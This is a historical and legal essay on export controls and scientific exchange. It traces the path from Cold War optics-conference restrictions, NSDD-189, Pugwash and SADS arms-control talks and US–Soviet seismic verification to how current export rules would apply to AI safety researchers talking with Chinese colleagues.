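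The biggest dispute came in August 1982, at an optics conference in San Diego. The night before it opened, the organisers received a telegram from the Commerce Department warning that some talks might break export rules. In the morning Pentagon officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the Defense Department had paid for their work and whether they had clearance to present it. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, although a later list from the National Academies gives 100 of 700. One engineer said that nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but that the penalties were frightening enough.

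Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or from work that the Pentagon had funded, so the government had some right to review them, but it had left the review until the last minute. Physics Today reported that many of the papers later looked likely to be cleared for the published proceedings. If so, the withdrawals kept the work from Soviet visitors only until the proceedings came out.

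### The Corson panel

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had already asked the National Academies to study the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, led the panel. Its members received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence, and six of them had wider access to classified material. They published their findings in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

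Intelligence officials told the panel that about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired came through Soviet and East European intelligence services. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. The officials attributed only "a small percentage" to contact with scientists and students. These figures are rough, and the 70% includes technology the services obtained openly as well as by spying. Tens of thousands of people in the Soviet Union sorted through unclassified foreign publications.

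To measure the harm properly, analysts would have had to track many pieces of information through four steps: the attempt to get it, the transfer, its absorption into Soviet technology and the resulting military gain. They knew a lot about the attempts but little about the military gains. The National Academies panel found well-documented cases of serious loss, none involving open scientific communication, but conceded that the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal. Still, the intelligence agencies did not produce a damaging case, although they had every reason to do so if they had one.

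The agencies worried more about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and do not fully write down. A visitor who spends a year in a laboratory can pick up far more of it than someone who reads the laboratory's papers. The Bucy task force had made much the same point about factories.

The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all four of these criteria:

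1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The government could classify research that met all four criteria and would soon lead to military products. For the few remaining "gray areas", the panel accepted two limits, provided the government wrote them into research contracts. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project, but not from classrooms or campus buildings. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author sent it to a publisher and request changes within 60 days, but the university would keep the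 right to publish.

In 1982, American policy was to help China modernise its industry, but the panel noted that the government was still restricting Chinese students and joint research.

### Reagan's 1985 directive

The government took three years to settle on a policy. One group of officials wrote seven drafts in early 1983 without agreeing on any of them. As late as April 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*, the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optics society and let speakers present some of them only if foreigners left the room.

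President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguished this from proprietary research, industrial development and production, whose results people ordinarily keep private. The central rule was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it, preferably before awarding the money.

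On paper the directive was more liberal than Corson's scheme, because it had no grey area between open and classified work. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone. A more sceptical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws, so researchers also needed an exemption in the export regulations.

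### How the exclusion works now

That exemption is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places know-how and software from such research outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Both company laboratories and universities can qualify. A sponsor may check a draft for patent problems or for its own confidential information, but the results lose the exemption if the sponsor can withhold them.

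The exclusion covers the outputs of research but not all of its inputs. A company's confidential data can still need a licence when it is used in an open project. Physical objects also remain controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) uses the example of British and American scientists who study the Marburg virus together. They can discuss their methods and results freely, but need a licence to send virus samples to Britain.

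The same regulations apply inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company shows controlled know-how or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not cover American permanent residents. A university can let a Chinese graduate student work on fundamental research without a licence, as long as it also intends to publish whatever it shows the student.

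### One conversation under today's rules

Suppose an American professor of AI safety wants to talk to a professor at a Chinese university on the Entity List. Entries on the list vary, so assume the university's entry has the same terms as the one for the Beijing Computational Science Research Center. That entry, which the University of Georgia's *Export Control* reproduces, covers every item subject to the regulations and carries a presumption that officials will refuse a licence.

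The two can discuss a published safety paper without a licence, despite the listing, because published information is outside the regulations. The American professor only has to be careful when questions go beyond the paper. An answer based on confidential consulting for an AI company, for example, could need a licence.

The law also usually lets professors discuss unpublished test methods from university research that they intend to publish and that no contract restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered a very similar case, in which an American tells a visiting Chinese expert on ceramics about new results, and concluded that a licence was "probably not" necessary. It added that the American should expect someone to debrief the visitor about anything of military value. The professors could even run a joint project. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November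 2025, allow research with listed universities as long as it stays fundamental.

If a researcher withholds some results because of security concerns, BIS treats those results as subject to the regulations, while the rest of the project stays exempt. Suppose the American professor discovers prompts that make a model give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and leaves them out of the paper for safety reasons. The professor would then need a licence to share the prompts with the Chinese colleague. The exclusion favours openness, which is not always safe, and helps least with findings that are too dangerous to publish.

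A temporary delay is harder to classify. Security researchers often give a developer a few months to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The regulations allow a short delay for patent checks and restore the exemption once any restrictions end, but do not mention this kind of delay. A cautious university lawyer would probably tell the professor to wait.

Researchers at AI companies have less freedom than the professor, because their employers can usually keep results as trade secrets. They can discuss a result once the company clears it for publication. Most private dialogues do not qualify as open conferences, because BIS requires that all technically qualified people be eligible to attend and that those present be allowed to take notes.

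Model weights are the least certain case. If a developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, the professor can share them. If a company keeps them secret, the professor would almost certainly need a licence and would probably not get one. Weights that a university has trained and plans to release should fall under the exclusion, but BIS does not discuss them in its main guidance, which it wrote in 2016.

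The AI Diffusion Rule would have made part of this clearer. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025) and excluded models with widely available weights (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). BIS removed that classification when it cancelled the rule. Know-how that has no classification of its own falls into a general category, and most Chinese recipients can obtain it without a licence, but a recipient whose listing covers all items still needs one. The repeal therefore helps the Chinese professor much less than it helps an unlisted Chinese company.

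### The order to Anthropic

Researchers also can't rely on the published rules alone, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter. It sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national, even an employee in the United States, could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and they returned on 1 July.

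In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic, unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and receives a reply. If it does, a Chinese scientist might need a licence to repeat a published safety test on an American model, even though the paper describing the test is free to read.

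Such an order would also harm American laboratories. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with undergraduate degrees from the United States. A deemed export rule would not apply to the many who have since become permanent residents, but a laboratory that had to exclude the others would lose some of its best staff.

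### Sanctions lists, visas and travel

Conference organisers and journal editors often struggle to tell the government's lists apart. According to Harvard's *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), Americans generally may not deal at all with anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals without a licence. The Entity List restricts only exports. BIS lets Americans deal with listed organisations in other ways, but calls any such dealing a "Red Flag", which can deter a cautious organiser.

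The engineering society IEEE and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, have each mistakenly restricted Chinese researchers more than the law required. In May 2019, after BIS had added the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List, IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the ban within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. In March 2026, the NeurIPS organisers announced that they could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations than the law required them to exclude. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding scholars to attend. The organisers apologised and limited the rule to Specially Designated Nationals.

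Export violations at universities seem to be few and often involve physical objects. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024), BIS said that year that universities had reported at least nine possibly illegal exports to listed organisations in ten years, including some of genetic material. Universities reported these cases themselves, so the true number is probably higher.

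Visa restrictions can prevent a conversation that export law allows. Since June 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Because the two statements conflict, a researcher planning a three-year project can't rely on either.

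China restricts travel too. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Beijing therefore also worries about tacit knowledge leaking, and the American exclusion does not address that concern.

Official scientific cooperation has also narrowed. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it regularly until it lapsed in August 2024. In December 2024 they extended it for five years, but only for basic research. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The agreement covers government agencies, so university scientists can still work together without it. A US government laboratory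 that wanted to test AI models with a Chinese partner would need another arrangement.

### Whether the 1985 line suits AI

NSDD-189 depends on a distinction between research, which people publish, and production, which they protect. In AI the two can be very close. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model based on it a year later. A developer who reads about a better training method can try it the same week without building a factory. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* concludes that the old approach of picking out narrow technologies for control is no longer valid.

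The government adopted the exclusion in 1985 despite early signs of this problem. Corson's panel had expected campus research on integrated circuits to merge into production technology. A Pentagon list of sensitive technologies that Physics Today printed in 1983 included AI for planning targets and interpreting photographs.

Corson's four criteria still help in judging the objection. AI research clearly meets the first, since it moves quickly into use. It often meets the second, because a training method is a production technique. Whether it meets the third depends on the paper, and some safety research would give a rival's military very little. Most published AI research fails the fourth, because the United States is not the only source and Chinese laboratories also publish a great deal. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 reasoning model, and American researchers soon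 copied parts of the method.

Ending the exclusion would also accomplish little unless the government restricted publication. Once a paper is online, banning an American researcher from discussing it with a Chinese colleague mostly deprives the American of the colleague's comments. Restricting publication would hide results from American and allied researchers too, and would face constitutional free-speech challenges. Such restrictions might be justified for a few exceptionally dangerous results, and the government can already classify work it funds.

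AI companies have reduced how much of their work the exclusion covers by publishing less about how they train their best models, since it does not apply to what they keep secret. The speed of AI progress is therefore a better argument for caution about long visits to frontier laboratories than for limits on open discussion. A Chinese engineer who spent six months at one would learn a great deal that the company never intends to publish, and the company would need to consider from the first day whether it needed a licence.

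## Unofficial talks between American and Soviet scientists

Even when the law allows scientists from rival countries to talk, they need a place to meet. In the mid-1950s American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons together. Over the next three decades private groups created several unofficial, or Track II, channels, while CoCom continued to restrict Soviet access to advanced technology. The participants mostly discussed the purpose of nuclear weapons and how many were enough. They had little reason to discuss how to build anything, so the talks rarely conflicted with the embargo.

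### The main channels

In July 1957, twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a 1955 manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. According to the historian Sachse, senior American scientists later tried to dissociate themselves from him.

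The Pugwash conferences became regular events. Pugwash (1966) reported in its newsletter that scientists from East and West drew up specific proposals together in four working groups at the 1966 conference in Sopot, Poland. Heads of state sent messages of support to the conferences in the 1960s, which Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) take as a sign that governments found Pugwash credible.

The Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS) group, a smaller group, grew out of Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1963, with money from the Ford Foundation. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged the Soviet side. The two sides first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers. The meetings were off the record, but Doty's committee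 sent regular reports to the foundation.

The Dartmouth Conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, were not limited to scientists. A US Senate report on a conference in Kiev in the early 1970s lists the banker David Rockefeller and Charles Yost, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, among the Americans. The participants discussed East–West trade, the environment and the United Nations, and issued a joint communiqué. Of these subjects, trade was the closest to export controls, and business leaders had more to say about it than physicists.

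The National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980, the same year it suspended its ordinary exchanges with the Soviet Academy. The members included Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, physicists who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons. Two of their Soviet counterparts were Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet Space Research Institute. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that both men learned a good deal about arms control from these senior Americans.

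### A meeting in Moscow, December 1967

Papers from one SADS meeting show in unusual detail how the talks connected with governments. In an October letter to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Doty (1967) wrote that he had heard the Soviet side had cleared the meeting with Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin. He had also heard that official arms talks probably could not begin before the 1968 American presidential election, but that scientists could start at once. Doty said his group had always kept Washington informed, and he asked McNamara for a new contact at the Pentagon.

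Officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency briefed the scientists on 5 December. They most wanted the Soviet Union to agree to official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). They also listed Soviet weapons they wanted to understand better, such as mobile missiles and a mysterious air-defence line near Tallinn. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, preferred the group to have no formal link with the US embassy and told the scientists to find an interpreter elsewhere. This separation meant the government could learn from the meeting without being responsible for anything said there.

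Seven Americans attended the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow, including Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. They met ten Soviet delegates, while silent observers sat in the back row. The observers included a first deputy defence minister, a general from the General Staff, a foreign ministry official and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow with their positions*.

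The American minutes list one delegate, Alexander Shchukin, as an academic from a Leningrad institute. He was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons production. In practice the meeting was close to Track 1.5, though the Americans thought it was a scientists' meeting.

The reports also reached officials through Kissinger, though nobody had planned it. Just over a year later, he became President Nixon's national security adviser and began negotiating privately with the Soviet ambassador.

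### The argument against missile defences

The main subject in Moscow was anti-ballistic missiles, which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that these defences would speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis. For example, if two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each and one builds a defence that can stop 200, the other can offset it by building 200 more missiles, at a lower cost than the defence. The first country then expands its defence, and both end up with more weapons without being any safer.

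Now suppose that both have such defences and that a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's missiles. The attacker's defences could stop the remaining 200, so the attacker would escape retaliation. Each government would know this and have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Real defences were nowhere near this good, but cautious military planners had to allow that they might be.

Missile defence also affected disarmament. Wiesner had once suggested that each country could manage with 100 to 200 missiles. With so few, even a modest defence might cancel out the other side's ability to retaliate.

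At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, American scientists led Soviet colleagues through the case for banning missile defences, which Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed. In the minutes of the Moscow meeting, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), Millionshchikov recalled that the Soviet delegates opposed the ban and did not even think it worth analysing. They believed nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive missiles. Memories of the destruction of the Second World War also made it hard to tell the Soviet public that it should go unprotected.

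Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of whether Track II talks deserve charitable funding, is the most detailed public test of the scientists' influence. Rani finds that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation became more sympathetic to the American view later in 1964, after informal meetings. The evidence comes from two American scientists who met him before and after. They may well have been right, but they had tried to persuade him, so they are not the best judges of whether they succeeded.

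Soviet leaders were harder to convince. When President Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara argued against missile defences. Kosygin rejected the argument, according to the encyclopedia article *ABM treaty*.

Six months later in Moscow, Doty said that each side overreacted to the other's weapons, producing an upward spiral. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, said the United States was putting several warheads on each missile because of Soviet defences, a point officials had suggested at the Washington briefing. Shchukin disagreed and argued at length that building defences was always morally right. Another delegate, Anatoly Blagonravov, conceded that defences could affect the number of offensive missiles but thought engineers would keep improving the missiles anyway.

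The US government had announced a missile defence that September, which did not help the American scientists. They explained that it would be "thin", able to stop a few Chinese missiles but not a Soviet attack. Lev Artsimovich, a physicist, replied that the Soviet side made no distinction between thin and thick defences. Shchukin said that a system too weak to affect the balance would be a cobweb.

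The Soviet delegates were much more interested to hear that the Americans would now discuss offensive and defensive missiles together. Millionshchikov welcomed "a certain shift in the views of his American colleagues". Judging by these minutes, the Americans had changed their views at least as much as the Soviet delegates had, which complicates the usual story that the Americans taught the Soviets. The meeting produced a list of about a dozen questions for further study, beginning with how to limit missile defences.

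Official talks were due to follow in 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. They opened in November 1969, less than three weeks after SADS met again in Moscow. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement limiting offensive missiles, as the Soviet scientists had wanted, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they cut this to one site each.

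### Whether the scientists changed Soviet policy

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues, who had access to the Soviet leadership and argued for limits there. The case that the Americans persuaded their colleagues is fairly strong. The case for what happened next is much weaker, because there is little direct evidence of what the Soviet scientists told their leaders. Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, 1994).

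Soviet officials eventually used the American argument, in public and in private. But Rani points out that they may have adopted American language to make negotiation easier, without believing it.

Soviet participants gave conflicting accounts of their influence. In December 1967 the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov complained that no government had carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Five years later, in a draft report, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties, including the ABM Treaty. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes the draft from the Academy's archive. Much had happened in between, but Millionshchikov was also writing to his superiors about the value of a project he led.

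Cost is one rival explanation. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in January 1964 that a major defensive system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's account of the conversation from his memoirs. Kohler thought Kosygin worried about military spending but was not sure that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, did. The Soviet Union also kept adding nuclear warheads quickly after 1972. Saving money therefore does not explain why its leaders limited defences much more tightly than offensive weapons.

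They may have done so because the defences did not work. In 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the system around Moscow. Its designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). If Soviet leaders understood this, they had almost nothing to lose by accepting the treaty, especially since it let them keep the Moscow system.

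Rani thinks Soviet leaders were about as likely to have given up on the technology as to still have hopes for it. Evangelista believes they still had hopes. The difference matters a great deal because leaders who had already given up would not have needed scientists to tell them that a working defence would be dangerous.

Official diplomacy could also have carried the argument to Moscow. Foster spoke to Dobrynin at about the time Ruina spoke at Udaipur, and Soviet negotiators heard the same case from American officials once formal talks began. Each government also had reasons to want a treaty whether or not it accepted the scientists' theory. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and from 1969 a treaty could also stop Safeguard, an American missile defence that Nixon planned to build at twelve sites. According to the National Security Archive,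 Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a way to check the Soviet threat.

Rani replies that Soviet scientists had more reason to trust American colleagues than Soviet leaders had to trust American officials. The scientists could also return to an objection at the next meeting. This argument has some merit, but the contrast is weaker because officials at the Washington briefing had advised the American scientists on what to say.

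The scientists probably helped Soviet officials understand the argument earlier and better than they otherwise would have. It is much less certain that the treaty depended on them. Rani rates the evidence that they changed Soviet government policy as positive but weak. In reply to a reader, Rani added that a treaty might have followed without the talks. If the talks had any effect, Rani wrote, it was to make Soviet negotiators willing to propose broad limits themselves. Rani chose Pugwash because it looked like a great success, so the case is weak evidence of how often Track II talks work.

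### Spies, propaganda and naivety

Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend Pugwash conferences, and in the early years the government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. Soviet delegates had to avoid contradicting Moscow while convincing Western colleagues that they wanted compromise. Critics could reasonably ask whether anything they said was sincere.

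State approval made the Soviet delegates' agreement less informative, but it also made them better messengers, because a dissident could speak more freely but could not take an argument to Brezhnev. The delegates also disagreed with each other at times. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defences and a military official opposed them, and the dispute attracted the attention of Soviet leaders.

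The KGB watched the meetings. Evangelista argues that this may have helped, because a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could report directly to the top leadership. But an agent's report might have distorted the scientists' arguments, and surveillance must have discouraged frank conversation.

The Americans in Moscow gave away little that was secret. Doty told the Soviet delegates that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers for delivering nuclear weapons, but Washington already published such figures. The American government used the meeting to collect information too, as its list of questions about Soviet weapons shows.

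The talks were much better at spreading an argument than at revealing military plans. Rathjens pleaded for an explanation of what the growing Soviet forces were for, but the Soviet delegates offered almost nothing. Some probably did not know the answer. Pyotr Kapitsa, a famous physicist, thought the United States had missiles in Spain until the Americans corrected him, and Millionshchikov said that Soviet information was "too thin" to discuss some details. Rani found no evidence that either government used Pugwash to share its plans for missile defence.

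Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to Physics Today's review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. This was hardly fair to the Americans at the Moscow meeting, several of whom had held senior advisory posts. When Millionshchikov said that arms limits required trust, Wiesner answered that basing military security on trust alone would be unrealistic. Wiesner and Ruina had also opposed missile defences when advising their own government, so they had urged restraint on both countries.

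### What kept the channels going

The channels that lasted brought the same people together repeatedly. Doty led the American side of SADS from 1963 to 1975, and Millionshchikov was his Soviet counterpart until Millionshchikov died in 1973. Soviet delegates often asked for time to study a question, so a single conference would have ended before they could answer. But relying on a few people made a channel fragile. Millionshchikov's death delayed the next meeting until 1974, and SADS stopped meeting after 1975, when its Ford grant ran out. Garwin brought some of the group's experience to the Academies' committee. He recalled his trips to Moscow with Doty's group in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*.

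The participants also had access to people in power. Evangelista notes that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. Velikhov, the clearest example of this access, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He later used that position to win approval for a joint seismic project with American scientists.

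By then the two sides had switched roles on missile defence. President Reagan announced a plan for space-based defences in 1983, and Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists to oppose it. Physics Today reported in 1989 that he wanted American scientists to help persuade Washington that missile defences would backfire. Reagan kept his programme. The committee also advised the Soviet government, in its studies, to develop cheaper countermeasures rather than copy the American programme.

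These contacts grew while the United States was tightening its export controls, whereas the ABM Treaty was a product of détente. Velikhov's committee needed visits, published physics and colleagues willing to argue, but not American machines or manufacturing know-how.

Private money and loose ties to embassies helped the talks survive political quarrels, up to a point. Doty opened the December 1967 meeting in Moscow by regretting how little contact the scientists had managed in the previous three years. The Vietnam War took up the whole second day, and Millionshchikov complained about American discrimination in trade. Shchukin recalled that the Soviet side had previously refused to make progress on arms until relations improved, and Doty asked whether that was still the position. After a long pause, Millionshchikov went back to the list of questions. The Soviet government, by contrast, delayed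 official arms talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the Office of the Historian at the US State Department.

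## Joint experiments on verifying arms limits

Unofficial talks alone could not settle whether the Soviet Union was keeping to its agreements on nuclear tests, because that was partly a question of measurement. Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet specialists worked together on such questions in three experiments. They had to take advanced instruments across the border while CoCom's embargo was strict, so trade controls directly affected this safety work.

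The dispute was over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing it, but the US Senate had not approved it, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited Reagan to do the same. American officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021).

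### Measuring an explosion from far away

An underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. Seismologists work out its yield, the energy released, in two steps, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, set out. They first calculate a magnitude from the fastest waves to arrive:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C,

where A is the height of the largest wave, T is the time it takes to complete one cycle, and C corrects for distance. They then compare the result with past explosions of known size:

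magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction.

The US government kept its values for a and b secret, but published studies put b at about 0.75. At that value, a wave that arrives twice as strong implies about 2.5 times the yield, so the correction for local rock matters greatly. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the shaking, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula overestimated the yield at 300 kilotons.

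In 1977, Air Force reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed such a correction. They recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the size of the tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the later accusations.

Estimates also scatter at random. In the 1970s American methods had a "factor of two" uncertainty: for a 150-kiloton explosion, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining different kinds of waves narrows the range. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

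F = K^(1/√n).

Averaging estimates from three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 if their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove the error from a wrong site correction, however, because that error shifts every estimate in the same direction.

Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were purely random, two such tests had about a 1-in-1,600 chance of both measuring 150 or less.

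### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In January 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev proposing to put instruments near the test sites in both countries. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalled that a Soviet diplomat ended this attempt by insisting that the letters also ask the United States to stop testing. Cochran then turned to the scientists' networks that had formed since Pugwash. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, he proposed the plan to Velikhov, who obtained Soviet government approval within a week.

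All the instruments were American, so the team needed US export licences before it could leave, as the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reported. Export controls had already stopped an earlier attempt. In 1979 American negotiators offered to set up a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new technology controls ruled out supplying the equipment.

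According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), the licence took little more than a week in 1986. Von Hippel and colleagues credit NRDC chairman Adrian DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration. Both cases involved the same kind of equipment and the same buyer country, so the outcome probably depended more on what officials wanted than on the technology.

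The first station began work on 9 July 1986, six weeks after the agreement. By the end of August there were three, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. The stations started with portable instruments on the surface. The permanent instruments went into boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from wind and other surface noise, and the most sensitive could record 100 vibrations a second. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes links to carry the data to a central computer. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, most of which private foundations paid.

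Soviet engineers learned something from the American equipment. A 1986 report by the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow found that the equipment performed about as well as the best Soviet instruments but was well ahead in technology and readiness for use. *The Soviet–American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history in Russian, quotes the report and describes how the institute then upgraded its own digital station, built around a Soviet computer. Export officials worried about this kind of learning, but here it mainly improved instruments for recording earthquakes and explosions, which would have done little for Soviet weapons.

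Visas caused more trouble than export licences. When five Soviet seismologists wanted to choose station sites around the Nevada test site in autumn 1986, the US administration required them to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of an American measuring method before visiting the sites. The Soviet government refused. The seismologists got seven days in the United States and picked the sites in California from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The United States put the same conditions on a second group in early 1987. The permanent stations in the United States were not installed until that October, over a year after the first Kazakh ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

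The Soviet military protected its secrets by making the scientists switch off the stations during nuclear tests. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before a test and sealed the instruments. The instruments could be restarted the day after the test, but the team had trouble getting back to the remote sites, and in the first two months the stations were off about half the time. The instruments closest to the Soviet test site therefore missed the explosions whose size was in dispute. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that seismologists could detect secret tests. Soviet censors also cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union, according to Amramina and Pilipenko.

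The scientists found partial ways around the shutdowns. A seismic wave loses the same share of its strength between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction, so recordings of American tests could help correct estimates of Soviet ones. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that one station had recorded a Nevada test within days of opening. The two teams also set off three chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk in September 1987, as *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* describes. The charges were only 10 to 20 tonnes, but all the stations detected them clearly.

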